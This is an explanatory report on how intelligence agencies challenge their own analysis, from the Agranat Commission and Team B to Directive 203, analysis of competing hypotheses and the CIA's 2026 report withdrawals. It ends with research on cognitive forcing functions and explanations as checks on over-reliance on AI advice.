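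The police had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves, and Cooke accepted that the force had been right to class the match as high-risk. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. An accurate report might therefore have led to the same ban, or to a milder measure, such as separating visiting supporters from everyone else.

Like ChatGPT in the humanities grants case, Copilot supplied material to people who already favoured a conclusion. Anyone at the force could have discovered that the match was invented by checking a list of fixtures. The exaggerated account of Amsterdam was harder to correct, because the officers would have had to look for evidence against their own view. Some of that evidence was in official Dutch reports that the force had already reviewed. According to the committee, the advisory group did not challenge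 the police account either, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

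## How do intelligence agencies challenge their own analysis?

Intelligence agencies assign people to argue against their analysis, and they make analysts write down their assumptions, sources and doubts so that others can check them. Israel and the United States adopted many of these practices after failures in which analysts had held on to a wrong idea. American agencies now have written standards for analysis, but people still have to decide whether a report meets them. In 2026 the CIA withdrew reports under those standards, which led to accusations of political interference.

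### Why agencies adopted formal challenge

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had seen their forces gathering, but believed that Egypt would not fight until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Its analysts explained the Egyptian troops near the Suez Canal as an exercise.

Six weeks later, the Israeli government set up a commission under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat. The Israel Ministry of Defense Archives' *Agranat Committee* says the commission's tasks included examining the intelligence available before the war and how civilian and military units had analysed it. The commission put most of the blame on military intelligence, then Israel's only source of intelligence analysis, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). Oren's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views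 in Intelligence Analysis?* says the commission also criticised the country's reliance on that one body.

Military intelligence then created a devil's advocate unit. Its officers criticise their colleagues' assessments and write papers arguing for the opposite conclusion. They can send these papers straight to senior decision-makers. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the sixteenth century, whose holder argued against candidates for sainthood. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, describes a little-known American effort to set up a similar programme after the 1973 war.

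A unit that challenges analysts is a complete remedy for an intelligence failure only if the analysts caused it. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) explains that Israelis still debate whether the analysts or the politicians who made the decisions were to blame in that case.

In 1976 a board of outside advisers to the president thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let a team of outside experts compete with the agency's own analysts. The outsiders, known as Team B, studied the same secret intelligence on Soviet forces as the agency's Team A. Team B's panel on Soviet aims concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and did not accept a balance of power.

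Team B reasonably objected that American analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But it treated missing evidence as a reason for suspicion. When it found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new kind of submarine detector, it suggested that they might have done so in secret. The organisers had also picked the panel on Soviet aims partly for its members' hard-line views, which made the panel's conclusion predictable.

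*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) gives the Soviet estimates of the Nixon and Ford years as an example of indirect politicisation, in which leaders make clear what answer they want without ordering it. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, worked at the White House under Presidents Biden and Trump. A competing team can expose a shared assumption, but leaders can also use such a team to pressure analysts indirectly towards the answer they want.

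The third failure was the judgement by American agencies in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. RAND's *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (Treverton and Gabbard, 2008) quotes two official inquiries. A commission found that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". A Senate committee concluded that most of the major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

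Congress responded to this failure and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. It also required the director to assign someone to ensure that agencies carry out alternative analysis, which means looking for other explanations of the same evidence.

### The American standards

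The director's office (ODNI) turned these aims into rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203. It issued the first version in 2007 and replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended. Of the directive's nine tradecraft standards, those on sources, assumptions, uncertainty and alternatives matter most for challenging a judgement.

Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including each source's access to the facts, its motives and the chance that someone is using it to deceive them. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to take their descriptions of secret sources from the original documents. If they change a description substantially, they must say so and explain why. This rule guards against what Hill calls qualification attrition, the loss of doubts and conditions.

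They must also separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Under such a rule, Israel's analysts in 1973 would have had to write that their forecast of peace assumed Egypt would wait for new weapons before attacking.

American analysts express likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 and "very likely" 80 to 95. The British range for "likely" is slightly narrower. Analysts in both countries state their confidence separately. American analysts may not give likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that an invasion is likely" breaks the rules. A reader could easily take it to mean that an invasion is very likely. But the directive does not define high or low confidence, so two analysts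 could use "high" for evidence of different quality.

Analysts should also assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when the evidence is uncertain or an improbable event would do great harm, and name the signs that would make an alternative more likely. They should tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies, and should not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

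### What each technique makes people do

Analysts can use structured techniques to meet these standards. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) explains that the designers of these techniques, mostly former intelligence officers, wanted to stop teams from settling on one explanation too early and then looking only for evidence that supports it. The techniques also leave a written record of the reasoning.

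In a key assumptions check, analysts list everything that must be true for their judgement to hold, then ask why they believe each item and what could make it false. In the earlier example of troops gathering near a border, an analyst who expects an exercise might be assuming that the army would need to call up reservists before an invasion. Once that assumption is written down, a colleague can ask whether the army has changed its plans.

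A devil's advocate would build the best case against the same judgement. Colleagues have less reason to punish the disagreement because arguing is the advocate's job. But they may also find it easy to ignore, since the advocate would have objected to any conclusion.

In a competing-team exercise, two groups analyze the same evidence separately and present rival cases, so each has a reason to look for what the other missed. The method takes at least twice as many people, and as Team B showed, the result can depend on who chooses them.

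A red team takes the adversary's side. Its members might play the adversary's generals and plan their next move, based only on what those generals know and want. If a spring attack looks attractive to them, their colleagues have a reason to doubt that it is too risky. The members must know the adversary well, or they will plan what they would do themselves. The 2004 act uses "red-team analysis" more loosely, to mean alternative analysis in general.

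Any of these techniques can become a formality if analysts do the paperwork after making up their minds. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article, warns that tradecraft may turn into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise".

### A worked example of competing hypotheses

The best-known structured technique is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

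1. List the possible explanations, preferably with a group of people who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including things that should have happened but have not.
3. Mark in a table whether each item fits each explanation.
4. Reconsider the explanations and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Rank the explanations, looking mainly at the evidence against each one.
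6. Test how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report the likelihood of every explanation, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the situation is changing.

Suppose the analyst of the border reports is considering three explanations: a routine exercise, an invasion and a bluff to win concessions. The table shows five invented items of evidence.

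| Evidence | Exercise | Invasion | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two armoured divisions have moved to the border | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The army is secretly sending blood supplies to field hospitals | Contradicts | Fits | Contradicts |
| The tanks have fuel for only three days | Fits | Contradicts | Fits |
| State television shows the tanks every night | Fits | Contradicts | Fits |
| The government has demanded control of a port across the border | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
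| Items against the explanation | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The movement of the divisions fits all three explanations, so it cannot help the analyst choose between them. Even if 150 of the 200 reports described tanks arriving, the choice would depend on the other 50. The National Research Council similarly notes that a government may put its forces on alert because it plans to attack or because it hopes to prevent an attack.

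Only one item contradicts the bluff explanation, so an analyst using ACH provisionally favours it. Heuer counts evidence against an explanation because evidence in favour is too easy to find. At least three of the five items would have seemed to support whichever explanation this analyst had started with.

The sixth step would show that this result is fragile. The government could be using state television to disguise an invasion as a show of force. If the analyst decides that the broadcasts fit an invasion, invasion and bluff will each have one item against them. If the fuel report then turns out to come from an unreliable source, nothing will contradict an invasion. The blood supplies are harder to dismiss, because the army is moving them in secret and a bluff works only if the other side sees it. An analyst who gives that item more weight might put invasion first.

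Heuer expects analysts to use this kind of judgement. He calls the count a rough ranking and tells them that they, not the matrix, must make the decision. This makes ACH more flexible, but it also lets analysts adjust the matrix until it supports the answer they wanted. Because the matrix is written down, a colleague can at least see which marks they changed.

The National Research Council objects that ACH gives no weight to how plausible each explanation was beforehand, which can change which one is most likely. Suppose each item of evidence is independent of the others and four times as probable under an explanation it fits as under one it contradicts. If the three explanations began equally likely, the bluff now has a 67 per cent chance of being right. But suppose the army has massed at this border 20 times before, for 17 exercises, two bluffs and one invasion. Starting from that record,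 the bluff still has the least evidence against it but only a 31 per cent chance of being right, compared with 65 per cent for an exercise and 4 per cent for an invasion.

Analysts can reduce this problem by adding the army's record to the evidence. They can do less about an explanation nobody has listed, such as the revolt in the earlier version of this example.

### The CIA's 19 withdrawn reports

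Written standards do not settle who should enforce them. On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the agency to retract or substantively revise 19 reports. The CIA (2026) said the reports did not meet tradecraft standards and were not "independent of political consideration", which Directive 203 also requires them to be. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified the 19 after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review under deputy director Michael Ellis agreed with the board.

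The agency released redacted versions of three reports, on women's part in recruiting for white extremist violence, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. *Biased Spies* (2026), an article supporting the decision in the conservative outlet PJ Media, quotes a senior CIA official who said that career officials had also reviewed the reports. The official objected that the first report discussed foreign debates about gender roles instead of actual threats of violence, and that the third relied on "unobjective" sources such as Planned Parenthood, an American provider of contraception and abortion.

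Directive 203 allows sources that have a point of view but requires analysts to describe the sources' possible bias, so the objection to Planned Parenthood as a source is strong only if the report failed to do that. The objection to the first report is mainly about relevance, which is a separate standard because a report can be useless to its readers without being politically biased. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar complaint when he said that such reports "contain no intelligence" (Lyngaas, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*).

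Cotton also blamed the Obama and Biden administrations for mixing politics with analysis. But the CIA published the contraceptives report in July 2020, during Trump's first term. The date makes it less likely that the analysts were trying to please a Democratic president, though they could have had their own political leanings under any president.

Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the president's daily intelligence briefing, read the three reports and concluded that the agency had not made its case. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he writes that the reports contain clear judgements, cite their evidence and do not recommend policy. He accepts that agencies should review old work but thinks that doing so in public teaches analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

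Other critics objected to the choice of reviewers. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, argued that intelligence professionals should make such judgements, in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The board's members include two former Republican congressmen and a former chair of the Republican National Committee, according to *CIA retracts and revises reports for 'bias' after review by Trump-appointed board*. The board is the successor to the one that pressed for Team B in 1976.

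Political appointees can still find real faults, and the professionals who wrote or approved a report have their own reasons to defend it. Outsiders could judge between them if they could see the reports and the reasons for each withdrawal. The CIA has not named the other 16 reports, and it did not explain in its announcement which standard each one broke. Curlee proposes that Congress require that every recall have a written reason, that the reason go to the intelligence committees, and that any dissent be preserved. Directors could still overrule their analysts, but other people could check why.

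Analysts can also lose their jobs despite following the standards. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government had not directed a criminal gang's activities in the United States. This undercut the administration's legal case for deporting alleged gang members. Just Security reports that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the council to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The council softened the wording but kept its judgement, and Gabbard fired its acting chair and his deputy.

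The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to lead the House intelligence committee from January 2027, says analysts have become hesitant to write about controversial subjects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. He plans to investigate whether they censor themselves. If they do, reviewing finished reports will not reveal it, because the withheld judgements were never written down.

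### How an assessment differs from a chatbot's answer

Five features of a good intelligence assessment help readers to challenge it. An ordinary answer from a chatbot has few of them.

| Feature | Intelligence assessment | Ordinary chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named author | An analyst or office that readers can question | No person who made the judgement |
| Recorded dissent | A note of who disagrees and why | Usually one answer, without the others the model might have given |
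| Stated confidence | Likelihood on a fixed scale, with confidence stated separately | Words such as "likely" with no agreed meaning |
| Traceable sources | A description of each source and its weaknesses | Sources that may be missing or invented |
| Separation of analyst from decision-maker | An analyst who does not choose the policy | A user who often asks the question and makes the decision |

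Real assessments can lack these features too. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note alleging that China's Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat President Trump. Curlee points out that it had no date, authoring office or description of its sources. Readers therefore didn't know whom to question or how far to trust the claim. Dissent is also useful only to people who can see it. Before the Iraq war, the public heard that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, while some experts' objections stayed secret.

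A chatbot will usually give sources, probabilities and a dissenting view if a user asks for them. But its objections come from the same model as its recommendation, whereas an agency's dissent may come from people with different evidence and a reputation to lose.

Separating analysts from decision-makers can make their work less relevant. Sherman Kent, who founded modern American intelligence analysis, wanted analysts to keep their distance from policymakers to stay objective. But Robert Gates, a later CIA director, warned that officials would not read analysis that ignored their questions. A chatbot avoids Gates's problem because it answers whatever the user asks. But it offers little of the protection Kent wanted, because a user who dislikes the answer can ask again, as Krafton's chief executive did.

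## Does structured challenge make analysis more accurate?

There is little evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) makes analysts more accurate. In the most informative experiment, analysts who used it did slightly worse than those who did not, though chance could explain the difference. Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers helped much more. Research on devil's advocates has had mixed results. Defenders of structured techniques reply that the techniques also leave a record that others can check, a benefit the experiments did not measure.

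### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. The analysts had 14 months' experience on average. One group had just taken their organisation's course in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and had to follow the method's eight steps. The other group had not yet taken the course and could work however they liked.

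They had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. For example, 90 per cent of the Conda were under 40, compared with 10 per cent of the Acanda. They also knew which of the traits the detainee had.

This problem has a correct answer, unlike most intelligence problems. The answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the detainee has a 46 per cent chance of being Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda. The table compares the two groups' answers with these figures.

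| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability (percentage points) | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100 per cent | 177 | 154 |
| Correlation between the analysts' ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between the analysts' ratings of each trait's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

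Only the last difference is statistically significant. The gap in accuracy is about 4 points before rounding, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from ACH being 2 points better to 11 points worse. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from ACH unlikely on this kind of task, though it does not prove that ACH does harm.

Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which traits were useful, but those who did this best were no more accurate than other ACH users. Among analysts who didn't use ACH, those who recognised the useful traits did give more accurate answers. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH makes people study the evidence one item at a time and then gives them a poor rule for combining it. They call this explanation speculative.

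Both groups did badly. On the study's figures, giving every tribe a 25 per cent chance would have produced an average error of about 13 points, well below either group's. Ignoring all 12 traits and using each tribe's share of the population would have produced an average error of about 10 points.

### What a count of contradictions leaves out

These analysts learned a version of ACH in which they rate each item of evidence against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. Suppose four items strongly support one hypothesis and a fifth strongly contradicts it. That hypothesis scores −2. A rival with almost no support and one mild contradiction scores −1, so ACH ranks the rival first.

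The National Research Council objects that ACH ignores how likely each hypothesis was beforehand. This objection matters most when one hypothesis describes a rare event. Suppose a secret source misses a meeting and his phone is switched off. The agency has records of 1,000 missed meetings. In 980 the reason was innocent, such as illness, and in 20 the police had arrested the source. Phones were off in 30 per cent of the innocent cases and 90 per cent of the arrests.

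An analyst using ACH might mark the phone being off as consistent with an arrest and mildly inconsistent with an innocent reason. An arrest then ranks first because nothing contradicts it. But in the records, the phone was off in 294 innocent cases (30 per cent of 980) and only 18 arrests (90 per cent of 20), so the chance of an arrest is 18 in 312, or about 6 per cent.

A second independent clue of the same strength would raise the chance of an arrest to 16 per cent, a third to 36 per cent and a fourth to 62 per cent. ACH ranks arrest first after one clue, but under Bayes' theorem it ranks first only after four. The agency might be right to act on a 6 per cent chance, because warning the source's contacts has little downside and could save their lives. But it would be wrong to tell a minister that the police had probably arrested the source.

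In the tribes problem, an analyst who ignored the population figures could also have ranked the least likely tribe first. If the four tribes had been equally common, the detainee's traits would have made Acanda the most likely, at 36 per cent. But the Acanda are only 5 per cent of the population, which makes them the least likely.

ACH may make this mistake more common. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) re-examined the same 50 analysts' work and found that those using ACH were less likely to use the population figures, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020).

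Agencies seldom have records of 1,000 similar events, so analysts will often have to estimate the starting odds from a few loosely comparable cases. But ranking hypotheses on the evidence alone, as ACH does, also assumes starting odds, because it treats the hypotheses as if they had started out equally likely.

### Other tests of ACH

Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on evidence that looked more like real intelligence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check and claims from two informants, with ratings on NATO's scales for source reliability and information credibility.

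This evidence used words such as "likely", so there was no correct answer. The researchers asked participants beforehand what probability they attached to each one, then checked whether their judgements were consistent with those probabilities. ACH users did no better than other participants on any measure.

ACH users may have been slightly less reliable. Each case had a mirror image, in which the same evidence pointed the other way. Participants' answers to matching cases differed by 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a gap just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. In their matrices, a claim they considered no better than a coin toss had about a third of the effect of one they considered certain.

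These participants were not analysts and were introduced to ACH by a single slide, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a trained analyst could achieve. It does provide some evidence against the idea that the structure of ACH alone makes people consistent.

Karvetski and Mandel summarise two other experiments. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. An analyst who did this would treat two reports of the same rumour as confirming each other.

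The older results are more mixed. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) gave 24 employees of a research corporation 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, the cause of which is still uncertain. Participants gave more weight to evidence that supported what they already believed. ACH reduced this bias only among those who had never worked as analysts. However, only 12 participants had worked as analysts, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit to them.

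Cheikes and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Folker, in which ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. The experiment is some of the best evidence for ACH because it measured accuracy and tested working analysts.

The case against ACH rests on fewer independent tests than the number of publications suggests. Mandel co-wrote most of the critical studies, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel reused the data from the tribes experiment. Whitesmith's result is valuable partly because it came from outside this group.

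### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tested two ways of improving the analysts' answers after they had given them. The first adjusts each analyst's probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, so the researchers subtract 5 from each. This correction cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. It also removed almost all the difference between analysts who used ACH and those who did not.

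The second method averages the corrected answers of several analysts. With all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61 per cent lower than at the start. Groups of only two or three achieved most of the gain from averaging.

The researchers got about as large a fall in error by averaging random numbers. The average of many random answers gives each tribe roughly 25 per cent, which happens to be fairly close to the truth in this problem. The combined answer of all 50 analysts was also barely more accurate than repeating the population figures.

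But averaging did bring out some knowledge. The more analysts' answers the researchers averaged, the closer the ranking of the tribes came to the correct one, while averaging random numbers did not improve it. If analysts make different mistakes, these partly cancel out and leave what the analysts have in common.

Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner of a classified prediction market, in which American analysts forecast world events and could see the group's combined estimate. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the agencies had reached on the same questions by conventional analysis. This is stronger evidence for combining judgements than the tribes experiment, because the analysts were forecasting real events and did not have a neat table of probabilities to work from.

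Brief training in probability may help too. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study by Mandel in which analysts gave probabilities for two possible answers to each of eight problems and then chose one. Only 53 per cent consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable. After a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning, 83 per cent did. An analyst whose conclusion contradicts their own probabilities has made a mistake somewhere, though consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

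### Devil's advocates

Reviews of the research on assigning someone to dissent reach different conclusions. A 2017 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, cites academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions. In some cases, people became more confident in the view they already preferred.

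Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is more favourable. It draws on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, finds moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works, and concludes that conflict tends to improve analysis.

Both conclusions could be right. A devil's advocate may improve the analysis by raising a problem the team had missed. But a team that listens politely and then dismisses every objection may feel that its judgement has passed a test, and become more confident without good reason.

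An assigned objection also carries less information than a sincere one. Suppose a team's judgements are right 70 per cent of the time. One colleague objects only when she disagrees, and she disagrees with 60 per cent of the team's wrong judgements and 20 per cent of its right ones. When she objects, the chance that the team is right falls to 44 per cent, before anyone has heard her reasons.

A devil's advocate objects to every judgement, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 70 per cent. The team can learn only from the advocate's arguments, and only if it can tell good ones from bad. An advocate is still useful where junior staff are afraid to disagree with their managers, because sincere objections may never reach the team.

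### What agencies know about their own methods

Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods at American intelligence agencies in 2014. None of these agencies routinely measured how often analysts used structured techniques or whether the techniques improved their work. The agencies graded samples of finished reports for quality but not for accuracy.

The researchers then carried out a small trial review of 63 intelligence papers:

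| Papers reviewed | Number | Showed use of a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The 18 papers in the last column make up 29 per cent of the total, though two of them used a technique only in a box or an appendix. More than half of the 18 set out alternative scenarios, and none openly used ACH. Some analysts may have used ACH without mentioning it, but Artner and colleagues think unreported use of structured techniques was unlikely in most of the CIA papers, because almost all of those papers described their methods.

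The reviewers thought that papers that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes and distinguished more clearly between assumptions and judgements. Many of the other papers predicted that current trends would continue and did not question the assumptions behind that view.

This is weak evidence that the techniques improve analysis. A paper that sets out several scenarios will cover more outcomes almost by definition, and analysts who chose to use a technique may have been more careful or had more time. The reviewers also did not check which papers turned out to be right.

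Coulthart's survey also suggests that many analysts do not use the techniques. Of the 80 he surveyed at an American agency, one in three said they never used them. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had been trained in them or thought them valuable.

Time pressure made no significant difference in the survey, although many of the people Artner and colleagues interviewed said analysts found the techniques too slow. Perhaps analysts overstate how much their deadlines keep them from using the techniques, or perhaps nearly all of them are so busy that differences in how busy they are matter little. If training matters more than time, an agency that wants its analysts to use a technique would do better to teach it than to extend their deadlines, once it knows the technique is worth using.

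### What the accuracy tests do not measure

Defenders of structured techniques say that accuracy is only one of their purposes. The techniques also produce a written record, which lets ministers and colleagues follow the reasoning and helps investigators find out why a judgement proved wrong. None of the experiments on ACH measured these benefits, and most tested people working alone, although analysts often use the techniques in groups.

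Defenders make a similar point about scenarios. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they might have to deal with, not to predict the future. A scenario about an unlikely coup could help a minister prepare for one, even if it made the analyst overestimate the chance of it happening.

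The tribes experiment also skipped the first step of ACH, listing the possible explanations, because the researchers gave every analyst the full list of four tribes. They told the analysts to assume that the detainee's answers were truthful, which analysts often cannot do in real work.

Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was unrealistic, but see no reason why ACH should work better on harder problems. This is a good argument about combining evidence, since a rule that fails with exact figures is unlikely to succeed with vague ones. It is less convincing about finding explanations, because an analyst who has to list alternatives might think of one they would otherwise have missed, and the experiment gave nobody the chance to do so.

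However, the benefits that defenders claim are mostly untested too, and the case for transparency so far rests largely on plausibility. Researchers could test it by planting errors in a set of assessments, giving some readers a matrix with each assessment and others only the text, and counting how many errors each group found.

A matrix can also make a judgement look more objective than it is. Suppose three analysts agree that five items mildly contradict hypothesis A, and they score each item −1, for a total of −5. They also agree that three items contradict hypothesis B more strongly, but they disagree about whether those contradictions are strong enough to score −2. Hypothesis B ranks below A if each of its items scores −2, for a total of −6, but above A if each scores −1, for a total of −3.

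| Analyst | Score for A | Score for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all three items −2 | −5 | −6 | A |
| Gives two items −2 and one −1 | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| Gives all three items −1 | −5 | −3 | B |

The analysts agree on almost all the evidence, but they reach three different results using ACH. A minister who saw only one matrix could not tell that the results differed. The record helps most when a colleague independently fills in a second matrix and the two analysts compare their marks.

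### What users of AI advice could borrow

A board that asks an AI adviser whether to buy a competitor could also ask for a written list of the assumptions and sources behind the recommendation. A finance director could then check whether the sources exist and ask what would follow if an assumption were wrong. But the board should not become more confident just because the AI has produced a matrix that ranks its preferred option first. ACH did not make trained analysts more accurate at combining evidence, and there is no obvious reason why a similar table would make an AI's recommendation more reliable.

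The board could also ask how often similar acquisitions have succeeded before it considers what is special about this one. If 40 out of 100 comparable deals paid off, anyone making an enthusiastic case for this one has to explain why its chances are much better than 40 per cent.

The benefit of averaging is harder to reproduce. Two or three directors could, with little effort, write down separate estimates of the deal's chance of success and average them. This would help less if they had all read the same AI recommendation first, because their mistakes would be more alike. Asking one model the same question 50 times and averaging its answers would reduce the random variation, but any mistake it made every time would remain in the average.

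## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance on AI advice?

Making people think before they see an AI's answer can reduce how often they follow wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject more good advice. Explanations often fail to help, and a citation that seems to support a wrong answer may make people more likely to accept it. Researchers have tested these safeguards mostly on short tasks with answers they could mark right or wrong. The case for organisational measures, such as keeping logs and naming a responsible person, rests mainly on argument and past failures.

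A safeguard can reduce over-reliance and still make decisions worse. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 90 of them correct, and a manager accepts them all. A new check leads the manager to reject five of the ten wrong recommendations, but also nine of the 90 correct ones. Over-reliance has halved, but correct decisions have fallen from 90 to 86.

### Making people think first

Medicine and aviation use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgements, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes. Researchers who add such steps to AI systems call them *cognitive forcing functions*.

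Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. One forcing step made participants answer before seeing the advice, another hid the advice until they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

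| Measure (per cent) | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Right answers on all questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but did not significantly change overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people scored about 67 per cent with a forcing step and 72 per cent without one. The steps therefore seem to have led participants to reject some good advice.

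The three steps did not differ significantly, so the study provides no evidence that recording an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. Participants also found the systems with forcing steps more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the steps significantly improved answers to questions the AI got wrong, but only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some studies suggest that forcing steps can make automation bias worse. Raees and Papangelis list forcing among the methods that helped in their review, but cite only one study of it.

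Starting a task without AI may help only when people have enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision. Some could use a language model from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. People who began alone wrote better essays than those who had the model from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse essays when they had 10.

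The extra 20 minutes barely helped people who had the model from the start. An executive with a free afternoon should probably read the papers before asking an AI, while one with ten minutes may do better to ask at once. However, the researchers scored the arguments in the essays and did not measure whether people resisted wrong advice. Participants rated their own thinking almost the same across the groups, so executives may not notice which approach works better for them.

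People who form their own view first can still give too much weight to the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, judgements moved about halfway towards the AI's predictions, and further under time pressure. This happened whether or not the system was accurate. A written first estimate lets a colleague see such a shift and ask what justified it, but does not prevent it.

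Rewarding accuracy may help too. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, the AI was usually wrong, and people with access to it almost stopped admitting that they did not know. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers. Most of the AI's effect on their willingness to admit ignorance remained, though. A company also cannot easily reward accuracy on decisions whose results take years to appear.

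### Explanations and evidence

A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so an explanation protects readers only if they check it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If an AI's answer that a contract allows early termination cites the clause, a lawyer can check it in a minute. Five paragraphs on why a merger will succeed may take as long to check as a new analysis would take to do.

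Evidence might work better because it lets people test the AI's claim against something outside the model. The fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two documents they could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

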